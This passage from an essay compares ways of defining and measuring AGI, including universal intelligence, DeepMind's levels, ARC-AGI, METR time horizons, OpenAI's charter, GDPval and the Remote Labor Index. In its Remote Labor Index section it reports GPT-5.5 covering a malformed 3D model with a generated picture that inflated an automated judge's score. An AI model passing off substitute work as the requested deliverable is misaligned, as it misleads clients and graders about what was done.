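This ranking fits the idea that intelligence should be general, but it depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, describing chess might also take only 3 bits. Both weights would then be 1/8, and the chess program would score higher, 0.125 to 0.1. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language can lengthen descriptions only by a limited amount, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link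 between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because finding an environment's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program as a description of it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Hutter don't consider this a flaw in their definition. They compare it with the definition of randomness as the absence of any pattern, which mathematicians use although no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If mathematicians instead defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

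To test agents in practice, Legg and Hutter suggest running them in a large sample of simulated environments, using a measure of complexity that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Even a perfect approximation would lack a threshold for human-level intelligence, which a definition of AGI needs. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high, because much of the human brain specializes in processing sensory input.

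### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues built their scale around human performance instead. They work at Google DeepMind, and Legg is one of them. After comparing nine earlier definitions of AGI, they proposed six principles:

1. Define AGI by capabilities, not by processes such as human-like thinking.
2. Measure both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
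3. Require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills, but not physical tasks.
4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to use.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI, not just an endpoint.

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in 2023.

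| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
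| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. For example, the language models of 2023 could write short essays at the Competent level but were only at the Emerging level on most other tasks.

The comparison group is people with the relevant skill, so an agent that repairs Django would be compared with programmers. Burnell and colleagues later proposed using a representative sample of adults instead. Hardly anyone is as good as the median professional at most kinds of cognitive work, so a "Competent AGI" would be more versatile than almost any person. Morris and colleagues nevertheless consider this level the best match for many older ideas of AGI.

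"Levels of AGI" doesn't supply a benchmark, and it leaves open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. It says the share will likely be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. It calls for a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. A critic can show that a system hasn't reached a level just by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Once a system passes most tasks, including the new ones, any remaining failures may be too unusual to matter.

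### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how people and AI divide the work. At Level 0, a person works without AI. At Level 1, AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task; at Level 2, a consultant that does substantial work on request; at Level 3, an equal collaborator; at Level 4, an expert that takes the lead while a person gives guidance; and at Level 5, a fully autonomous agent.

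More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. Someone with a fully self-driving car might drive it manually for pleasure, to teach a learner, or because bad weather has blocked the sensors, even though the car's abilities stay the same. Similarly, a company could have an AGI and use it only to make suggestions.

Morris and colleagues rate capability and autonomy separately, but Feng and colleagues' three-part framework combines them by requiring an AI at Level 2 or 3 to work without human intervention. If a firm had a person approve every change its AI made to Django, the AI would have less autonomy under Morris and colleagues' scheme, but its capability grade would stay the same. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, it isn't clear whether the AI would still be at Level 2. Their framework also includes robots and computing hardware,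 which *Levels of AGI* does not require for AGI.

A system's capability can be hard to separate from its interface. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write instructions that produced its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use. This conflicts with their fourth principle, that a system should be judged by what it could do.

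*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to the grid's two columns, because they see a system's generality as a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality instead. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scheme also lacks a fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing benchmarks, and those decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind. The company has since turned partly to abilities, with a framework of ten faculties from Burnell and colleagues, who describe the levels as a first step towards it.

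### Chollet's objection that developers can buy skill

The levels rank systems by how well they do their tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet had already argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system skill at a task by building in their own knowledge of it or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and respond to any other situation with the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it could master the game, but it could hardly deal with anything new.

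OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was a real example. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

We can reasonably infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a grandmaster must have learned it, using a general ability that could have been used to learn something else. This inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in another way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it has encountered before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice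 at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. By this definition, an agent that repaired Django after reading one programming manual would be more intelligent than one that needed a million examples, even if their repairs were identical.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about universality. He compares intelligence to the physical fitness of an athlete, who may be good at running, swimming and climbing but would be helpless on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that a test of human-like intelligence should use tasks within human reach and assume only knowledge that people have from birth. In his view, this includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with goals, as well as a sense of small numbers and basic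 geometry.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. An experienced doctor who is now slow to learn new techniques may still be very good at difficult diagnoses. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one, and he agrees that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done. For example, if a website has the Django bug, a repair that depended on a million examples is as useful to the owner as any other.

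### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper came with a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. In 2025 a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, introduced rules with several steps.

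ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and made each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. Only 25 of the games are public.

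The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by counting actions in the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the score for each completed level:

level score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>)

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The baseline comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time, so most people would score below 100%. For example, someone who took 14 actions would score 51%.

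In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% in a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning and 62.7% in the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from December, including a winning score of 91.25% in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

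| Test | Human results | High scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 30 seconds per puzzle | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 5 minutes per puzzle | 91.25% (Fields Model, December) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | People solved every game | 62.7% for $26,098 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness that preserves reasoning | The same games and baseline | 99.9% for $18,817 (GPT-6 Astra, September); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December) |

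GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. However, its $18,817 cost averages about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while a person can finish most of them in a few minutes. The score excludes this cost because the foundation counts only actions that affect the game, not the computation behind them. The foundation does publish costs, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots them against the scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

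Some of this skill may also come from extensive training on similar puzzles, as Chollet's objection would predict. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the style of a test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that work, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numerical code for colors, although the testers hadn't mentioned the tests or the code. Opus 5 also improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

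GPT-6 Astra's result is still strong evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar games quickly, because the games were private and the designers made them different from the public ones. But Chollet's definition also takes account of all the experience a system had before the test, while the score covers only what happens during the game. Nobody can work out a model's full efficiency without knowing how much similar material it trained on. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, the foundation says that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of AGI, since the test covers only closed environments.

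### METR's time horizon

A test with a maximum score stops being informative once systems reach it. The research organization METR uses a scale with no maximum, the length of the tasks an AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks on which the AI has a 50% success rate.

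METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how each agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where a larger *b* means a steeper fall. At *t* = *h*, the probability is one half.

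Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). These two points give a *b* of about 1.37. On the resulting curve, the model would complete 91% of tasks that take a person 10 minutes, 26% of two-hour tasks and 5% of eight-hour tasks. An employer who needed an 80% success rate could therefore rely on it only for tasks of up to about 20 minutes, although the headline figure, its 50% horizon, was nearly an hour.

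The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not how long an agent can work unattended, and the agent may need much more or much less time. It also reflects only the kinds of tasks in the set. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a computer could score all of METR's tasks automatically, and training works best on tasks like these. Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty for AI. AI fails at some simple spatial reasoning problems but quickly completes some jobs that would take people extremely long.

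OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, horizons would grow from 110 minutes to 16 hours in about 22 months, and to a working month of 167 hours in just under four years. Progress seems to have been faster. By October 2026, METR had a rule excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend line, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). This suggests that some models had already passed 16 hours, and that the tasks no longer measured them well.

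Equal multiples on this scale may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Past doublings between about 2 and 30 minutes are a weak basis for predicting how fast horizons will grow beyond that range.

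A definition of AGI based on time horizon would need a threshold, and the curve doesn't provide one. A horizon of one month on software tasks would be remarkable, but it wouldn't establish that a system could do a month of every other kind of work. Other benchmarks, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, cover a wider range of paid jobs.

### Passed benchmarks and moving goalposts

The main complaint about task-based definitions is that researchers replace each test once AI passes it, which would mean that no system can ever qualify. In the 1970s, psychologists and computer scientists expected a machine to need planning, learning and many of the other abilities people use to play chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by relying largely on brute-force search, and chess no longer seemed to be a test of intelligence. Language models later passed some versions of the Turing test,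 in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, and Morris and colleagues now consider the test insufficient. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who respond to every success of AI by saying that it isn't thinking.

Chollet replies that these critics were often right. They had expected a machine to need general intelligence to play chess, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. On this view, the critics discard a bad test but keep the same definition. Legg and Hutter's comparison with randomness supports this reply, since a sequence that passes every known test for randomness may still have a pattern that a better test would reveal. OpenAI also had good reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified, because models had memorized answers and some tasks were flawed.

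This defense is convincing when someone can show how a system passed a test without the ability in question, but weaker when the only evidence against the test is that a machine has passed it. The ARC Prize Foundation has kept its definition of AGI while replacing its tests, and it calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". But in March 2026 it cited the scores below 1% as a sign of what AI still lacked. If those scores were evidence of a gap, the near-perfect scores six months later are evidence that AI had largely closed that gap, even if others remain.

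Levels make it harder to deny progress, because a system that passes a test can move up a level without anyone having to call it AGI. But they don't settle when to stop changing the tests. Morris and colleagues would stop once the remaining failures no longer matter in practice, though they give no rule for deciding when that is. Testers could address complaints about changing tests by publishing their criteria before the results are in, including which tasks and score would count as AGI and which flaws would justify throwing out a test.

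## Definitions by economically valuable work

Some definitions of AGI rely on paid work instead of tasks that researchers invented, because employers and customers judge paid work every day and lose money if they judge it badly. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The main argument for this definition is that it concerns the effects of AI that most people will notice. An AI's score on colored puzzles is of little use to a translator deciding whether to retrain or a government planning for unemployment. They also can't answer such questions with the ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues, who set out to define human-level AI, not economy-level AI.

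Success at paid work is also harder to fake than success on a benchmark. A model that has memorized the fix for the Django bug can pass that item on SWE-bench Verified, but a company with a different bug won't pay for that fix. This protection depends on real customers, because once researchers turn paid work into a fixed set of tasks, developers can train models for it as they can for any other test.

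OpenAI's wording has varied. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever, who were both leaders of the company, wrote "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is closer to an ability-based definition.

### What the charter leaves open

The charter's definition depends on how "most" is measured, which could be by hours worked, wages earned, or the number of occupations on an official list. Morris and colleagues exclude physical work, but the charter doesn't, so an AI without a robot body might never qualify. It's also unclear whether unpaid work counts. Looking after one's own children, for example, has obvious value but earns no wage.

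"Outperform" could refer to quality or to cost. An AI that fixes bugs slightly worse than a programmer at a thousandth of the price would win many contracts, while one that fixes them slightly better at ten times the price would win few, even though "outperform" more naturally refers to quality. The charter also doesn't specify whether the AI has to outperform the average worker or the best one.

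"Highly autonomous" is the hardest term to define precisely. An AI might do a week's work alone but need a person to write a detailed brief first and an expert to check the result. If needing such checks rules a system out, a law that requires a doctor's signature could prevent a medical AI from counting as AGI, however good its diagnoses are. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by rating autonomy separately from capability.

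### An economy of three occupations

The choice of unit for "most" can decide the verdict. Imagine a town with 100 workers, who all work the same number of hours.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 50 | $20 | 50% | 25% |
| Cooks | 30 | $20 | 30% | 15% |
| Programmers | 20 | $120 | 20% | 60% |

Suppose one company sells an AI that programs better than people but can't do anything else. It outperforms people at most of the town's work if work is measured by wages (60%), but not if it is measured by hours (20%) or occupations (one of three). Another company sells a robot that is better than people at care work and cooking but can't program. The robot outperforms people at 80% of the work by hours and in two of the three occupations, but at only 40% by wages. Anyone who counts wages would therefore call the programming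 AI an AGI but not the robot, and anyone who counts hours would do the reverse.

Counting occupations also makes the result depend on how occupations are classified. If the town's statistics office splits programmers into web developers, database specialists and testers, the programming AI now does three occupations out of five. It therefore passes on the occupation count too, although neither the AI nor the work has changed.

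No single unit for measuring economically valuable work is right for every purpose. Hours show how many people's working lives an AI could change, which matters for unemployment. Wages are a better guide to how much money a company could make by selling the AI. But wages also reflect how scarce a skill is, so they don't reliably measure how necessary the work is. For example, care work would be just as necessary if it paid twice as much.

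Weights also affect real rankings. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that AI's first trillion dollars of revenue will come from the few sectors where advanced AI pays off most, so a test of AI progress shouldn't choose work by its share of the economy. Their test covers 11 fields, including chip design and finance, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. But Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that safety filters interfered with the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and that GPT-6 Astra ranks first when those three fields are excluded.

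### AGI in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI that could settle a business dispute. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

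The charter's wording was too vague for that purpose. The companies didn't publish their 2023 agreement, but in December 2024 The Information reported its test for AGI, citing documents OpenAI had given investors. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is a different standard. A very popular product might earn $100 billion without being intelligent, as the iPhone example showed, and an AI that outperformed people at most work might earn much less if competitors sold equally good ones.

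In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last only until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The two companies would also keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. In February 2026, the companies said they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether it had been achieved.

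Two months later, the companies largely removed the need for a verdict by replacing the disputed concept of AGI with dates and a payment cap that both could plan around. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

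### GDPval: experts compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals to try to measure how much paid work AI can do. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the US economy. Within each sector, it chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

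Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, so every occupation counts equally in the score, although wages determined which occupations were included.

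Other experts from the same occupation receive the request with two unlabeled products, one by a human and one by an AI, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Removing the labels didn't always hide the source, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose products matched or beat the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, while the older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. When experts re-examined products with which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

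These results also show how far apart quality and cost can be. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts and 474 times more cheaply, if nobody checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens if an expert reviews each product and redoes the ones that aren't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the expert's review time, *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and *w* is the model's win rate. *R* averaged 109 minutes and *H* averaged 404, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes, only about 11% less than the expert would need alone. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been faster working alone. By this formula, a model saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of comparisons, because below that rate reviewing its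 work takes longer than its successes save. The calculation doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes that a reviewer misses.

More recent results are harder to interpret. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain shows progress, but not how close either model is to the professionals. OpenAI had given no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so EconoTimes (2026) treats it as an open question whether that model met the charter's standard.

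### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses complete projects from the freelance market instead. Most of the 240 projects are past jobs that freelancers on Upwork agreed to sell to the researchers. They include animated advertisements, architectural plans, video games, music production and data analysis. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the longest took over 100 hours and the most expensive cost over $10,000. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

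An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver everything the client ordered. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, writing and code for interactive charts.

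Weighting projects by their dollar value changed the ranking even among these few successes. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects, more than GPT-5, but its projects were worth $858 and GPT-5's were worth $1,180. Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much the total cost of the projects falls if a client uses an AI wherever it does an acceptable job for less money. If three projects cost $100, $300 and $600, and an AI can do only the first, for $10, it completes a third of the projects but reduces the total cost by only 9%, from $1,000 to $910.

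Scores have since risen quickly.

| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Fable 5.2, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Better models account for only part of the rise, because by mid-2026 the testers were also using stronger harnesses. These had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the first agent's work until it approved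 the work or the budget ran out.

Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and using such programs is one of the things AI agents do worst.

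### Why the two measurements differ

GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index in the same month. AI might therefore have seemed much closer to meeting the charter's definition when judged by GDPval than by the Remote Labor Index.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Freelance projects more often involve 3D models, video or sound, and the agents of 2025 were bad at reviewing their own visual and audio work and correcting it. Freelance projects also have many parts, and a single corrupted file can make the whole delivery unacceptable.

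The length of the work seems a less likely explanation. Freelance projects took people 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and GDPval's win rates fell as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline among the freelance projects, so METR's time horizon doesn't fit them. In mid-2026, models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, was still too hard for them.

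Stricter grading doesn't explain the gap either. On GDPval, a usable product loses if it is slightly worse than the expert's, while evaluators for the Remote Labor Index can pass such a product if it meets the brief equally well and a client would accept it. The reliability of the grading may matter more, since GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, compared with 94% for the Remote Labor Index. When graders often disagree, the weaker product sometimes wins by luck, which raises a low score.

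Both tests leave out a lot of valuable work, including physical labor, teamwork and talking to clients to find out what they want. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length to make the tasks more realistic, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. Even a perfect score on both tests would therefore not show that an AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

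### When machines change which work is valuable

One objection to the charter's definition is that the set of valuable work changes as machines take it over. In 1900, about 40% of American workers had farm jobs. Tractors and harvesters took over most of that work, and farming now employs less than 2%. If someone in 1900 had defined AGI as machines that outperform people at most of the work of the time, farm machinery would have met much of the definition without being intelligent.

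Updating the list of work creates the opposite problem. In the imaginary town, programming made up 60% of wages. Suppose the programming AI becomes so cheap that programmers' pay falls from $120 an hour to $20. Programming is now only 20% of the town's wages, so the AI no longer does "most" of the work. It stops counting as an AGI because its success lowered programmers' pay, and the remaining work consists largely of what machines can't yet do.

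Mazeika and colleagues suggest a reply based on the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do their next jobs, because those jobs needed general abilities it lacked. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have such abilities and could do new jobs as they appeared. On this view, the way to tell an AGI from a very useful tool is to give it work that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

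This is a good reply, but it changes the definition. The evidence for AGI becomes a system's ability to learn the next job, rather than how much of the economy it can handle. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence. It also means testers have to keep collecting new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways, so a fixed set of past projects will gradually stop representing what clients pay for.

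### Capability and adoption

Another objection is that the economy reacts slowly to new technology. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because companies had to reorganize their work and governments had to change rules. If a definition requires AGI to show up in employment or output, a system could be capable enough for years before it met the definition.

Supporters can answer that the charter requires systems to outperform people, not to replace them. A system can be capable of a job that nobody has given it, which is why Morris and colleagues count what a system could do. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* offers evidence of such unused capability, which it calls a "capability overhang". It reports that a typical heavy user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. Business use was still growing fast in 2026, when weekly requests to the most advanced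 models per active business user rose 3.5 times between April and November, according to OpenAI research that Newsroom America summarizes. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in persuading customers to use them more.

But slow economic effects can also mean that the models are less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a "productivity paradox" in which AI beats people on more and more benchmarks while its effect on the economy grows more slowly. They attribute this partly to the benchmarks, which favor work that is easy to grade and which developers sometimes train for. They gave models regular staff tasks from their own institute, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,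 scored 65% on average.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Adoption takes time, but even the best model failed more than half of the freelance projects in November 2026, and faster adoption wouldn't have changed that.

The answer about capability also weakens part of the case for an economic definition. Paid work is hard to fake because customers spend their own money on it, but they can judge a system's work only after adopting it. Judging it earlier requires a test such as GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. As with any other benchmark, systems may be trained on the test, graders may be unreliable, and some kinds of work may be missing. Keeping projects private and using human judges reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

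### Many narrow systems

The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a large collection of specialized programs might meet the definition together. One could do taxes, another translate contracts and a third drive trucks, even if none of them could learn the others' work. Even one narrow system can meet the definition if the occupation it takes over earns most of the wages, as with the programming AI in the imaginary town.

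Someone interested mainly in jobs and incomes could accept this result. If a machine takes a truck driver's job, it doesn't help the driver that the machine can't do taxes. But it is odd to call the collection of programs a general intelligence because, unlike a general intelligence, it would need people to build another program for each new job.

The simplest remedy is to require a single system to do most of the work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index already come close to this, because they test each model on every kind of task in the set. Their scores can therefore understate what AI can do for a company that chooses a different model for each job. On GDPval, for example, GPT-5 was best at plain text and Claude Opus 4.1 was better at every other type of file, so a company that used both could have done better than with either alone.

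## Whether measured abilities predict performance on tasks

A company that wants to give an AI a new kind of work needs to know whether it is likely to succeed. Dividing intelligence into reasoning, memory and other abilities explains something about the system if the separate scores predict its success on new tasks better than one overall score does. Otherwise, the division adds little beyond a more detailed report.

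### Two hypotheses that could fail

On the single-score hypothesis, each system has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. A common formula for the chance of success is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *β*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the system's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 88% when the ability is two units higher. A system with a higher *θ* is more likely to succeed at every task, so the hypothesis fails if two systems predictably change places, with one better at tasks that need memory and the other at tasks that need vision.

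The profile hypothesis predicts such reversals. According to the hypothesis, each system has several ability levels, each task has several demands, and comparing the levels with the demands improves predictions for new tasks. The tasks have to be new because, with enough separate scores, some combination will fit old results. The hypothesis fails if the extra scores don't make predictions for new tasks more accurate.

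### From three factors to one

Researchers first approached the question with factor analysis, the method behind psychologists' lists of human abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of text). Ryan Burnell was later first author of Google DeepMind's framework of ten faculties.

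Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50). A single score would hide this difference between the factors. However, the sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

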